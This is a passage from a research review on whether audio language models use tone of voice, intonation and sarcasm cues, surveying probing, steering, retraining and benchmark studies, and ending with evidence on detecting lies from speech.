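This casts doubt on the study's conclusion that information about style never reaches the language model inside Chroma. The team did not probe that model, because CKA between styles was close to 1 throughout it. Whisper's CKA scores were nearly as high, so CKA can't establish the conclusion. Probe accuracy in Chroma was 57% at the start of the next component and 80% twelve layers later. The words were the same in every style, so the information about style must have come from the sound, either in a form that the earlier probe missed or by another route.

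### The leakage ratio

To find out what the models' answers depended on, Koduru and colleagues defined a leakage ratio. Let *t* be the tone a model reports, *x* the sentence and *e* the speaking style. Then

leakage ratio = NMI(*t*, *x*) / (NMI(*t*, *x*) + NMI(*t*, *e*))

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 if two quantities are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose a model hears "Go to hell!" and "You're coming tomorrow", each spoken once happily and once sadly. If it answers "angry" to both versions of the first sentence and "neutral" to both versions of the second, the ratio is 1. If it answers "happy" or "sad" according to the delivery, the ratio is 0.

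| | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with the sentence | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.140 |
| NMI with the style | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.374 |
| Leakage ratio | 97.7% | 84.4% | 27.2% |
| Leakage ratio, sentences sorted into seven groups | 78.7% | 31.8% | 2.0% |
| Sentences with the same answer in all seven styles | 30.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

Chroma answered "angry" to "Go to hell!" in all seven styles, including laughing and whispering. For a sentence about the weather forecast, Chroma answered "neutral" every time, while Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" when the speaker laughed and "whispering" when the speaker whispered. For a few sentences that name an emotion, such as "I am really, really happy," none of the three models changed its answer with the speaker's delivery.

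Koduru and colleagues warn against reading the ratios as absolute probabilities, because the dataset has many more sentences than styles, which pushes every ratio towards 100%. To check this, they sorted the sentences by vocabulary into seven groups, the same as the number of styles. The order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma's ratio fell from 84.4% to 31.8%, meaning that its answers depend more on style than on content when the sentences are grouped. Grouping by vocabulary is crude too, since it may put angry and cheerful sentences together. The contrast between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni is large with or without grouping, but Chroma counts as "content-driven" only without it.

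### When the words contradict the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces a harder test called VoxParadox. It has 2,000 clips of synthetic speech, divided equally among ten properties such as age, emotion, pitch and number of speakers. In every clip, the words describe the voice falsely, for example by calling an elderly voice a child's or a sad voice happy. The model answers a multiple-choice question about the voice, and the options include the true answer and the one the words suggest.

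Across 12 models, answers matched the voice 15.3% of the time and the words 64.3% of the time. Answers from GPT-4o Audio, a commercial model that OpenAI has since replaced, matched the voice 8.6% of the time and the words 81.6% of the time. People who listened to a sample of 200 clips answered correctly 80.9% of the time.

The team then played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, loudness and much of the voice's character. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose to 43.9%. Guessing would score about 27%, so roughly half of the gain came from the words no longer misleading the model. The rest shows that the model could pick up something from the voice when it couldn't make out the words.

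Qwen2.5-Omni, whose low leakage ratio in Koduru and colleagues' study suggested that it used tone of voice well, was right on only 8.0% of VoxParadox clips and 3% of those about emotion. The two results are compatible because most of Koduru's sentences don't mention the speaker's tone, which leaves the model free to use the delivery, while the words in every VoxParadox clip state an answer. A low leakage ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model will follow the voice when it conflicts with a direct statement.

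### Where the information weakens

A third study, *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), probed the 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for a speaker's age, gender and emotion. It used synthetic voices, and the words they spoke gave no hint of any of the three.

| | Koduru and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
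|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Style easiest to read in late layers | Pitch, loudness and speed easiest to read in early or middle layers | Not probed |
| Projector | Little loss | Often a clear drop | Not probed |
| Language model | Little loss in Qwen2-Audio, gradual loss in Qwen2.5-Omni | Still readable, and speaker identity becomes easier to read | Strong in the first seven layers, then falls to near chance |

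All three studies found that the language model receives information about the voice, but that its answers mostly don't reflect it. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), emotion was easier to read at the projectors of Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5 than in untrained copies with random weights. For a fourth model, Phi-4, the evidence was weak on recordings with matched words.

The findings about the encoder probably disagree because the probes had to detect different things. Whispering or laughing changes many properties of a sentence at once, and a late layer can combine them. Telling apart three clips that differ only in loudness depends on a single property that is of little use for transcription, so an encoder trained on transcripts may not keep it.

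VoxParadox is also flawed as material for probes, because a probe could get the right answer from the words alone by reversing what the speaker claims. The test has only two genders, and its emotions come in two fixed pairs, happy with sad and angry with neutral, so a speaker who claims to be happy apparently always sounds sad. Pang and colleagues repeated the analysis on natural speech from VoxCeleb2, a collection of recordings of celebrities, and found similar patterns, which is better evidence.

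The results conflict most on the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, where Koduru and colleagues' probe was 74% accurate and Yang and colleagues found almost nothing. Both teams averaged activity over the recording, so averaging doesn't explain the difference. Yang's team trained its probes on samples of only 100 recordings per category, while Koduru's dataset had about 10,600 recordings. A probe with thousands of weights can easily miss a weak signal in so few examples. Synthetic emotion may also be a subtler signal than whispering.

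### How far retraining closes the gap

Pang and colleagues tried two fixes. Giving the language model more information should help if the main problem is that information doesn't reach it, and retraining is needed if the model doesn't use what it receives. They built a module that gives the language model a mixture of five encoder layers, weighted according to the question, instead of only the last layer. They then retrained the language model, and finally trained it to favor correct answers over incorrect ones. None of the training used VoxParadox.

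| Accuracy on VoxParadox | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.4% | 14.9% |
| Two middle encoder layers added, language model unchanged | 19.8% | Not reported |
| Language model retrained on the last encoder layer only | 34.8% | 45.7% |
| Language model retrained on the mixture of layers | 60.0% | 68.7% |
| Same, plus training on preferences | 65.2% | 72.3% |

Information from the extra layers made little difference until the language model learned to use it. Retraining without the extra layers helped much more, and combining the two worked best. These results are stronger evidence than the probes that both problems are real. The share of answers that followed the words fell from 68.5% to 22.6% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 70.3% to 16.0% in Qwen2-Audio. Scores on a general test of speech understanding barely changed for Audio Flamingo 3 and improved by 4.6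 points for Qwen2-Audio.

Yang and colleagues retrained only the first 15 language-model layers on pairs of recordings in which different kinds of speaker ask the same question. They scored each reply 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was generic and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The average score for emotion rose from 0.015 to 0.503 in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.018 to 0.625 in Kimi-Audio. The averages for age and gender rose from at most 0.1 to about 0.95. GPT-4.1 wrote the example replies used in training and judged the results, so the scores partly measure how well the models learned GPT-4.1's criteria for a suitable reply.

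The child-safety part of this test uses 70 requests, spoken in synthetic child voices, that are reasonable from an adult but risky from a child, such as how to fix a broken lamp. Before retraining, 7.1% of Qwen2.5-Omni's replies and 4.3% of Kimi-Audio's took the child's voice into account. Afterwards the figures were 97.1% and 98.6%, although the training had not included these requests. New voices may be harder, as Kimi-Audio's share of suitable replies on gender fell from 96.5% to 68.5% with voices from another speech synthesiser.

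In the same study, the team retrained only layers 15 to 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, and the scores for age and gender still reached 0.745. Some information about the speaker must have reached those layers, so the probes that scored near chance must have missed it. But the score for emotion stayed at 0.018, and in Kimi-Audio all three scores stayed near zero. How much information is lost inside the language model therefore seems to depend on the model and the property.

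Koduru and colleagues retrained only Qwen2-Audio's projector, to make style easier to read and content harder. A classifier attached to the new projector recognised style with 93.3% accuracy, but the leakage ratio hardly changed (97.7% before, 97.9% after) and Qwen2-Audio recognised fewer laughs than before. The team concludes that a linear projector can't separate style from content. A simpler explanation is that the training rewarded only the classifier's answers, so nothing in it trained the language model to use the clearer signal.

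### Units that affect answers about emotion

Retraining shows what a model can learn to do. To find out whether the original models use any of their information about emotion, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, intervened on single units in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They proceeded as follows:

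1. Ask the model to choose the speaker's emotion from five options, and keep the recordings it gets right.
2. For each unit in the language model's feed-forward layers, measure how often it is active during each emotion.
3. Assign the unit to the emotion during which it is most often active, and score it by its lead over the runner-up.
4. Select the top 0.5% of units for each emotion.
5. Switch these units off, or amplify them, while the model answers questions about other recordings.

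For example, a unit that is active 40% of the time in angry speech, 25% in sad speech and less for every other emotion has a lead of 15 percentage points and is a candidate for anger. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over emotions and three collections of recordings.

| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units off, matching emotion | −13.5 | −11.7 | −14.6 |
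| Units off, other emotions | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Random units off | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Units amplified, matching emotion | +2.7 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Units amplified, other emotions | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Random units amplified | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

For example, switching off the units for anger mainly reduced accuracy on angry speech. The effect is substantial, given that Qwen2.5-Omni started at only about 46% accuracy and guessing would score 20%. Units found in one collection of recordings often had the same effect in another, though least reliably for neutral speech.

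Random units are a weak control because many of them may do little in this task. Zhao and colleagues also selected the units that were most often active during an emotion, without comparing emotions. Switching these off in Audio Flamingo 3 lowered performance by about 35 points on both the matching emotion and the others. The small effect of the originally selected units on other emotions is therefore more convincing evidence that they are specific than the comparison with random units.

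It is less clear what these units are specific to. A gain of 2.7 points on one emotion is almost cancelled out by a loss of 0.6 on each of the other four. Amplifying the units for anger seems to make the model answer "anger" more often, without making it better at telling angry speech from other speech. The units may represent the conclusion that someone is angry, however the model reached it. The recordings don't use the same words for each emotion, so the model could base that conclusion on what the person said rather than their tone of voice.

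In a follow-up, *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the speech experiment in three models and again found losses on the matching emotion, of 5.3 to 14.9 points. They also selected units using photographs of faces. Switching these off impaired recognition of the same emotion in speech, and switching off units selected from speech affected recognition of emotion in faces, so the units shared between the two can't be responding only to sound.

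Comparing recordings that have the same words but different tones of voice would help settle the matter. A researcher could play happy and sad versions of "You're coming tomorrow" and check whether the units for sadness respond differently. They could then switch those units off and see whether the model's answers still reflect the tone of voice.

In a model's own speech, too, information can be present but hard to control. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. Probes could read emotion at every layer, even from speakers they had not trained on. Kuli then steered the model towards each of four emotions while it read out fixed sentences. Steering towards sadness worked, according to an automatic emotion classifier, but speech steered towards anger or surprise more often sounded happy. Random directions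 had little effect. The directions for anger and surprise were nearly as similar to each other as two directions for anger built from different speakers.

### Why the words usually win

Training on transcripts is a plausible cause, because it rewards an encoder for treating all deliveries of a word alike. Pang and colleagues found that CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, kept information about the voice through its last layer. They suggest this explains why Audio Flamingo 2, which has a CLAP-based encoder, achieved the highest score on VoxParadox, 30.9%. However, much of that score came from the gender task, where the model was right on 99% of the clips. Excluding that task, its average is about 23%, no better than guessing, and it was right on none of the clips about emotion.

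Even a perfect encoder would feed a language model trained to predict text, which becomes good at extracting whatever helps with that task. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) found that the language models in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio roughly doubled the readable information about words, while information about the speaker's identity fell by 8% to 39%. Words can also interfere with emotion recognition at earlier stages. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026), emotion recognisers became less accurate when tone and words disagreed, including those built on the audio encoders of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

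The preference for text also appears when the misleading words are written. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) paired recordings with text that contradicted them, for instance by describing a woman's voice as a man's. The models followed the text 78% of the time on average. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could read the speaker's gender perfectly after the projector, but by a gradient-based estimate, the text had about 18 times as much influence on the answer as the audio.

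Banerjee and colleagues then tried to make the model rely more on the audio. Amplifying the audio activity did not help, and amplifying it to five times its normal strength left the model unable to do the task. Weakening the text's influence worked better. In layers 10 to 21, they stopped each word of a free-form answer from drawing directly on the false claim, and the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. Multiple-choice answers did not improve, perhaps because the model had already copied the claim into its activity for the question and the options. Most tests of audio models use multiple choice, so they could miss this kind of improvement.

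Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, had more success with amplification. They computed the difference between a model's activity on a recording and on silence, and added more of this difference near the output. This raised the accuracy of two Qwen models on a general audio test by up to eight points, without retraining. The test covers much more than tone of voice, so the gain may not extend to emotion.

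Koduru and colleagues consider the training objective the main cause, since Qwen2.5-Omni was trained to produce speech, which needs a tone, and Qwen2-Audio was not. But Chroma also produces speech, and it recognised style hardly better than Qwen2-Audio. On VoxParadox, Qwen2.5-Omni did worse than Qwen2-Audio. Learning to produce speech may therefore help a model detect how something is said, but it doesn't train the model to rely on the voice when the words conflict with it. Pang's and Yang's retraining, which rewarded answers that depended on the voice, had much larger effects.

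### The trouble with acted emotion

Nearly all of this evidence comes from actors or speech synthesisers. Koduru and colleagues used four speakers, whose laughing and whispering are easy to distinguish from ordinary speech. A worried caller who is trying to sound calm may produce much weaker vocal cues for a probe to detect, so 85% is probably an optimistic estimate for everyday speech.

A further problem with synthetic speech is that no speaker felt the emotion, so the correct answer is whatever the researchers told the synthesiser to express. For VoxParadox, an automatic classifier then removed clips in which it did not detect the intended emotion. Human listeners identified the emotion in the remaining clips 60.9% of the time, while the retrained Qwen2-Audio reached 77.5%. The model may have learned the conventions that synthesisers and emotion datasets share, and it probably doesn't recognise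 emotion better than people do.

Contradictions that researchers write on purpose are also unusual, but models have trouble with natural mismatches too. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how far words and voice naturally differed in acted sentences, television dialogue and unscripted online videos, rating the words with an emotion dictionary and the voice with a trained network. In all three collections, a larger mismatch made errors more likely when a model heard the audio. OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 was right up to 90.7% of the time on the acted sentences, whose words were written to express the emotion. A high score on such material is weak evidence that a model uses tone, because the words alone can reveal the emotion.

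## Can models tell what a speaker intends from how it is said?

A speaker's intent could be anything from asking a question to planning a fraud, and a recording is seldom enough to tell which. Researchers have therefore tested narrower distinctions that depend heavily on delivery. A person who says "You're coming tomorrow" may be asking or stating, sincere or sarcastic, sure or unsure. Lying is harder to detect because a liar tries to sound sincere.

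### Relative pitch and pitch accents

Tang, Hamilton and Chang (2017), in *Intonational speech prosody encoding in the human auditory cortex*, recorded from electrodes over the superior temporal gyrus and found sites that responded to a sentence's intonation, among others that responded to speech sounds or the speaker's identity. The intonation sites tracked relative pitch (pitch compared with the speaker's usual range) rather than absolute pitch in hertz.

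Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Human cortical encoding of pitch in tonal and non-tonal languages*, calculated relative pitch as

*z* = (log *f* − *m*) / *s*

where *f* is the pitch at one moment, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the speaker's log pitch. Suppose a man's pitch centres on 120 Hz and a woman's on 200 Hz, and *s* is 0.2 for both (using natural logarithms). A pitch of 180 Hz then gives *z* = 2.0 for the man and −0.5 for the woman. He has raised his voice sharply, while she is slightly below her normal pitch.

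The team fitted encoding models to 541 electrodes in 11 Mandarin speakers listening to Mandarin. At 112 electrodes, relative pitch and its movement explained variance that no other feature did, compared with 42 electrodes for absolute pitch. The effects were small, at most 6% of the variance for relative pitch and 2% for absolute pitch. Most of the 112 electrodes followed either the height of the pitch or its movement, and few followed both strongly. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words and English does not, but an electrode's tuning was similar whichever language the person heard. Electrodes in native English speakers also followed relative pitch, so adjusting pitch for the speaker's voice seems to be a general part of hearing.

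English speakers also use pitch to mark single words. In *Neural Coding of Fundamental Frequency and Processing of Discrete Pitch Accents*, McHaney, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe the four most common of these pitch accents, using the name "Malcolm" as an example. In the standard notation, H is a high tone, L is a low tone, and the asterisk marks the tone on the stressed syllable.

| Accent | Pitch | Meaning |
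|---|---|---|
| H* | Shallow peak on the stressed syllable | New information, as in an answer to "Who has the book?" |
| L* | Low dip | Important, but already known |
| L+H* | Early, steep peak | Contrast: Malcolm, not somebody else |
| L*+H | Late, steep peak | Uncertainty, as in "Malcolm? He doesn't have the book" |

The last two accents both rise steeply and differ mainly in when the pitch peaks. A system that averaged pitch over the whole word could therefore mistake doubt for contrast.

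McHaney and colleagues recorded EEG from 38 adults listening to an audiobook, averaged each person's responses to each pitch accent, and trained a network to tell the averages apart. It was right about 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each average combined responses to many words, so this method can't detect doubt in a single "Malcolm". Recordings from electrodes inside the brain suggest that the processing begins in Heschl's gyrus, which encodes pitch accents before higher speech areas process meaning, according to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Transforms Speech Pitch into Meaning*. This gyrus contains primary auditory cortex and lies inside a fold that surface electrodes like Tang's don't reach, so the finding is compatible with Tang's.

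No one appears to have tested whether audio language models interpret the late rise as doubt. In the closest result, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised only 3.8% of recordings spoken in a confused style. Research on intent in these models has focused on questions and sarcasm.

### Not heard, misread or not used

*Represented but Ignored*, by Linkai Peng and Baorian Nuchged (August 2026), distinguishes three reasons a model might mistake a question for a statement. The encoder or projector may lose the intonation, so that it never reaches the language model. The language model may receive the intonation but misinterpret it. Or it may represent the intonation correctly but fail to use it in the answer.

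The study tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5. The intonation test used 430 recordings of 72 people from across the UK reading three sentences, such as "He is on the lilo", both as statements and as questions. The emotion test used two collections of acted speech. Pairing each of the four models with each of the three collections gives twelve cases, but DeSTA2.5 had trained on one of the emotion collections, so excluding that pair left eleven.

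All four models encode intonation, as shown by probes at the projector that distinguished questions from statements with 71% to 81% accuracy, about 20 to 25 points higher than in untrained copies of the models.

Peng and Nuchged used the logit lens to examine how the language model interprets the sound just before it answers. At each layer, they compared the scores for words such as "question" and "statement". They summarised the comparison as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement. Guessing gives 0.5. In eight of the eleven cases, the best layer reached 0.81 or more, so the right category was readable inside the model. The other three cases, all involving emotion, scored between 0.56 and 0.63.

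They measured use with a recovery score:

recovery = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Each term in the recovery formula is the share of recordings in a category that the model labels correctly. For the baseline, the model gets only a transcript, and for the reference, it also gets a written description of the delivery, such as "(asking a question)". In a supplementary test on emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.159 at baseline, 0.371 with audio and 0.970 with the description. Its recovery was (0.371 − 0.159)/(0.970 − 0.159) = 0.26, so hearing the voice gave it about a quarter of the benefit of being told the emotion. Audio Flamingo 3 had a recovery of 0.60 in the same test.

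In seven of the eleven main cases, the category was readable but the answers fell short of the reference. In the only other readable case, Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on one of the emotion collections, with no clear shortfall. Results for intonation were much worse.

| Model | Information about question or statement (maximum 1 bit) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 36% |
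| Phi-4 | 0.41 ± 0.19 | 31% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.23 ± 0.28 | 30% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 1.00 | 0% |

The middle column shows how much a linear probe on the same layer reduces uncertainty about whether the speaker is asking a question. In the first three models, the AUC for intonation was between 0.81 and 0.83, but the probe extracted less than half a bit, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the margin of error includes zero. AUC can be high even when the probe extracts little information, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that gave every question a 55% chance of being a question, and every statement a 45% chance, would have a perfect AUC of 1 but would reduce uncertainty by only 0.14 bits. Peng and Nuchged therefore treat intonation as less readable than emotion.

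DeSTA2.5 is the exception. The probe separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" to every recording unless the text indicated a question. This is the study's clearest example of unused information, but the test has only three pairs of sentences, and in one of them a word changes too ("We live in Ealing" becomes "You live in Ealing?"). A probe that learned how these few sentences sound as questions might do worse on new ones.

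### Pushing the answer

To check that the readable signal affects the answer, Peng and Nuchged steered the model from "statement" towards "question" at the layer where the lens worked best, while the model was preparing its answer. They did the same for happy against sad speech and angry against neutral speech. The answers moved in the expected direction in all 18 cases.

Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 14% of the questions in this part of the study with no intervention, 74% with the intervention at α = 1, and all of them at α = 3. Patching activity from a question into the matching statement roughly tripled the model's odds of answering "question", and the reverse swap cut the odds to about a third. Patching at the first layer had almost no effect. Changing between 33 and 102 features of a sparse autoencoder also produced the target answer in nearly every case.

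These figures count only one side of each contrast, so a model that answered "question" to everything would score 100% on questions. Peng and Nuchged caution that the interventions push answers in one direction and do not restore correct judgement. Interventions strong enough for full recovery also produced the answer "question" for some statements.

One would expect this from steering, which raises all the "question" scores by roughly the same amount and hardly changes their order. It works much like moving the threshold in SSL-AASIST, the fake-speech detector whose scores ranked recordings well but fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. Qwen2.5-Omni may have a similar problem with questions. If its scores have bell-shaped distributions, an AUC of 0.83 would allow about 75% accuracy at the best threshold, which is much better than missing most questions.

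The location of the intervention also limits what it can show. The best layers are near the end of the network, where the model is already forming its answer, and the lens tests for the same words the answer will contain. Changing the activity there shows that the answer depends on it, but not how the model got from the pitch of the voice to the word "question".

### What models take for sarcasm

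Sarcasm tests whether a model can use tone of voice when it conflicts with the words. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and its successor Qwen3-Omni on 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms and 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy, after filtering out the audience's laughter. The models received the transcript, the speech, or both. In other conditions, they removed frequencies above 300 Hz from the speech, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps the melody and rhythm.

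Adding speech to the transcript made Qwen3-Omni more likely to label a clip sarcastic. In English, the share of all clips that were false alarms rose by 9.8 percentage points, and the share with missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 points. In Mandarin, false alarms rose by 8.6 points and misses fell by 9.7 points. The drop in misses means that the model detected more sarcasm, although the paper's summary reports more false alarms with no better detection. Total errors rose slightly in English and fell slightly in Mandarin. Qwen2.5-Omni's results hardly changed in English.

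The researchers then measured 66 features of pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. They compared sarcastic clips with sincere ones. Among the sincere clips, they also compared those that the models labeled correctly with those that the models mislabeled as sarcastic only when given the audio.

| | Sarcastic clips have | False alarms have |
|---|---|---|
| English | Louder peaks, lower pitch, longer duration | Higher pitch peaks, wider pitch range, more pauses |
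| Mandarin | More total pausing, longer duration, more rises and falls in pitch | Higher average pitch, more irregular pauses |

In English, the sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcasm tended to be high-pitched, although the sarcastic clips were lower in pitch than the sincere ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a stereotype of expressive speech. However, these false alarms differed only slightly from correctly judged clips, by at most about 0.4 standard deviations.

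An experiment provides stronger evidence. The team took other sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones) and lengthened the pauses. The models then called 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips sarcastic. The same edits changed 5% to 17% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model. Making the opposite edits to sincere clips that the models had called sarcastic corrected 30% to 56% of those errors.

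Both experiments started with clips for which the answer could change in only one direction. Any disturbance to the sound might have changed some answers, so the figures probably overstate the effect of pitch and pauses. Lowering the pitch of the sincere clips by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) separated words from prosody by using four versions of each recording: the original, one with flattened pitch and loudness, one with speech sounds blurred so that the words were hard to understand, and one with both changes. In a fifth version, a synthetic voice read the transcript neutrally. They measured how well Qwen3-Omni's scores ranked sarcastic clips above sincere ones.

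| Version | English AUC | Mandarin AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| Words kept, pitch and loudness flattened | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Prosody kept, words blurred | 0.370 | 0.549 |
| Both changes | 0.343 | 0.471 |
| Neutral synthetic voice | 0.687 | 0.695 |

The English scores below 0.5 arose because sarcastic clips were longer, at 5.8 seconds on average compared with 4.5, and the model gave longer clips lower sarcasm scores when it couldn't understand the words. After Sun and colleagues balanced the clips for duration, the model still scored higher when clips kept their words than when they kept their prosody, by 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Mandarin.

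The words must account for most of the advantage of the version that kept them, because the synthetic voice, with its own timing, did slightly better still. The advantage might also have come partly from rhythm, because the version that kept the words also kept the original timing and pauses, which Chen and colleagues had found to be among the strongest signs of sarcasm in Mandarin.

Prosody without words raised the model's sarcasm score for 83% of English clips and 75% of Mandarin clips, compared with versions that had neither prosody nor words. But the scores rose almost as much for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones, and the model still answered "not sarcastic" every time. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss the effect of prosody, but the higher scores alone might wrongly suggest that the model understood it.

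The original delivery did help in English when the model could also understand the words, with an AUC of 0.775 compared with 0.687 for the synthetic voice. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that their false alarms arise because the model compares the voice with the words and takes an expressive delivery of a literal sentence as a sign of mockery. A model using that strategy will catch some sarcasm but also misjudge people who are simply excited.

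### When the words are enough

A model that favours words over voice isn't necessarily making a mistake. "Are you coming tomorrow?" is a question however the speaker says it. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much each channel reveals by training classifiers on transcripts and on audio. The information that a channel *X* provides about a property *Y*, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, is

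MI(*Y*; *X*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(*Y* | *X*) is what remains once *X* is known. The contribution of prosody is then roughly MI(*Y*; audio) − MI(*Y*; text), because the audio contains the words as well.

| | Prosody adds | Audio compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.20 bits | More than 10 times as much information |
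| Emotion | 0.46 bits | More than 10 times as much |
| Question or not | 0.38 bits | 2.4 times as much |

The ratio is lowest for questions because English word order often identifies them. The figures imply that the text provides about 0.27 bits and the audio about 0.65, out of a possible 1. Prosody still adds more information about questions than about sarcasm, where even the audio removed only 22% of the uncertainty. The ratio for sarcasm is high mainly because the text classifier got almost no information from single sentences.

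The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and may have missed a lot. In the study by Sun and colleagues, which used the same 690 sitcom clips, Qwen3-Omni ranked sarcasm well above chance from a neutral reading of the words. Some of the audio's advantage may also come from studio laughter, which Chen and colleagues had to filter out of a larger version of this collection.

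Yadavalli and colleagues also note that earlier sentences would make the text more informative. In CLASH, adding the preceding dialogue as text raised Qwen3-Omni's AUC from 0.471 to 0.673 on Mandarin clips with both words and prosody removed. A model given a long conversation can reasonably rely less on the voice than one given a single sentence.

How a listener should interpret the voice also depends on how likely each meaning was beforehand. Suppose that in everyday conversation, "You're coming tomorrow" is a statement nine times out of ten, and that a certain rise in pitch is six times as common in questions as in statements. When a listener hears the rise, the odds of a question go from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%, so "statement" is still the better answer even though the listener has made full use of the voice. In an experiment where half the recordings are questions, the same rise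 should lead to odds of 6:1, a probability of 86%.

A model that expected questions only as often as they occur in everyday speech would miss many of them in such an experiment and get a low recovery score. This could account for some of the underuse that Peng and Nuchged found. It can't explain the result for DeSTA2.5, which never answered "question" however clear the intonation was. For the other models, researchers could test the explanation by telling them that half the recordings are questions and checking whether the gap closes.

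### When only the voice signals a norm

The voice matters most when the same harmless words call for different responses depending on who says them and how. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VoxSafeBench* with requests that are acceptable from a calm, sober adult. A child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, an agitated speaker asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, and a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. The table shows how often models gave a warning or refused because of the voice.

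| Model | Child | Agitated speaker | Slurred speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning before it answers | 18.5% | 1.3% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3% | 20.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5% | 16.3% | 76.1% |
| Best text result, with the voice described in words | 92.5% | 88.8% | 100% |

The models evidently have the norm, since text models nearly always applied it when the prompt described the speaker. Wang and colleagues also found that most audio models recognised the cues in the same recordings far more often than they acted on them, and the gap was especially large for children's voices. This matches the unused information that Peng and Nuchged found for questions, though researchers cannot inspect the commercial models' internal activity.

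The text results are a demanding standard because they are the safest scores from three models, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Most rows therefore compare one model's responses to audio with a different model's responses to text. Writing "The speaker is a child" also hints that the speaker's age matters, whereas a voice is always present and usually irrelevant to the request. The same objection applies to the recovery score, whose reference condition describes the delivery in words. However, most of the recordings are synthetic and the cues are deliberately obvious, so models may do worse with subtler voices.

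How often a model should act on such cues is also debatable. Slurred speech may come from alcohol, but it may also come from a stroke or a lifelong speech disorder, in which case a refusal would be unfair. Other tests in *VoxSafeBench* examine cases where the voice should make no difference. In one, two speakers say the same words, one calmly and the other emotionally, and the model has to judge their competence. The fair answer is that the words give no reason to prefer either speaker. Gemini 3 Pro gave this kind of neutral answer for 53% of English recordings that stated the differences between two people in words, but for only 4% when the voices alone conveyed them. A model that chooses one speaker may be picking at random. However, in tests that swapped the speakers' order to rule out a preference for the first or second voice, several models still chose in line with common stereotypes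 significantly more often than against them.

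## Can a lie be heard in a voice, by people or by machines?

Psychologists have measured how well liars succeed in sounding sincere, and the results suggest how much a speech model could hope to detect.

### How much lying changes a voice

The best-known review of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which combined 116 studies of 158 possible signs of lying, from facial expressions to choice of words. According to *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), several cues, including vocal pitch, were related to lying, but too weakly to be of much practical use. Each cue varies widely between people, and even within one person who is telling the truth.

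A later meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt combined 41 studies of nine features of speech, such as pauses, speech rate and errors. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012) reports that only two of these features were reliably linked to lying. Liars spoke at a higher pitch (*d* = 0.268) and took longer to start answering (*d* = 0.177), where *d* is the difference between the averages for lies and truths, divided by the standard deviation. If the pitch of men's truthful answers averages 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, a *d* of 0.268 puts the average lie at about 125 Hz.

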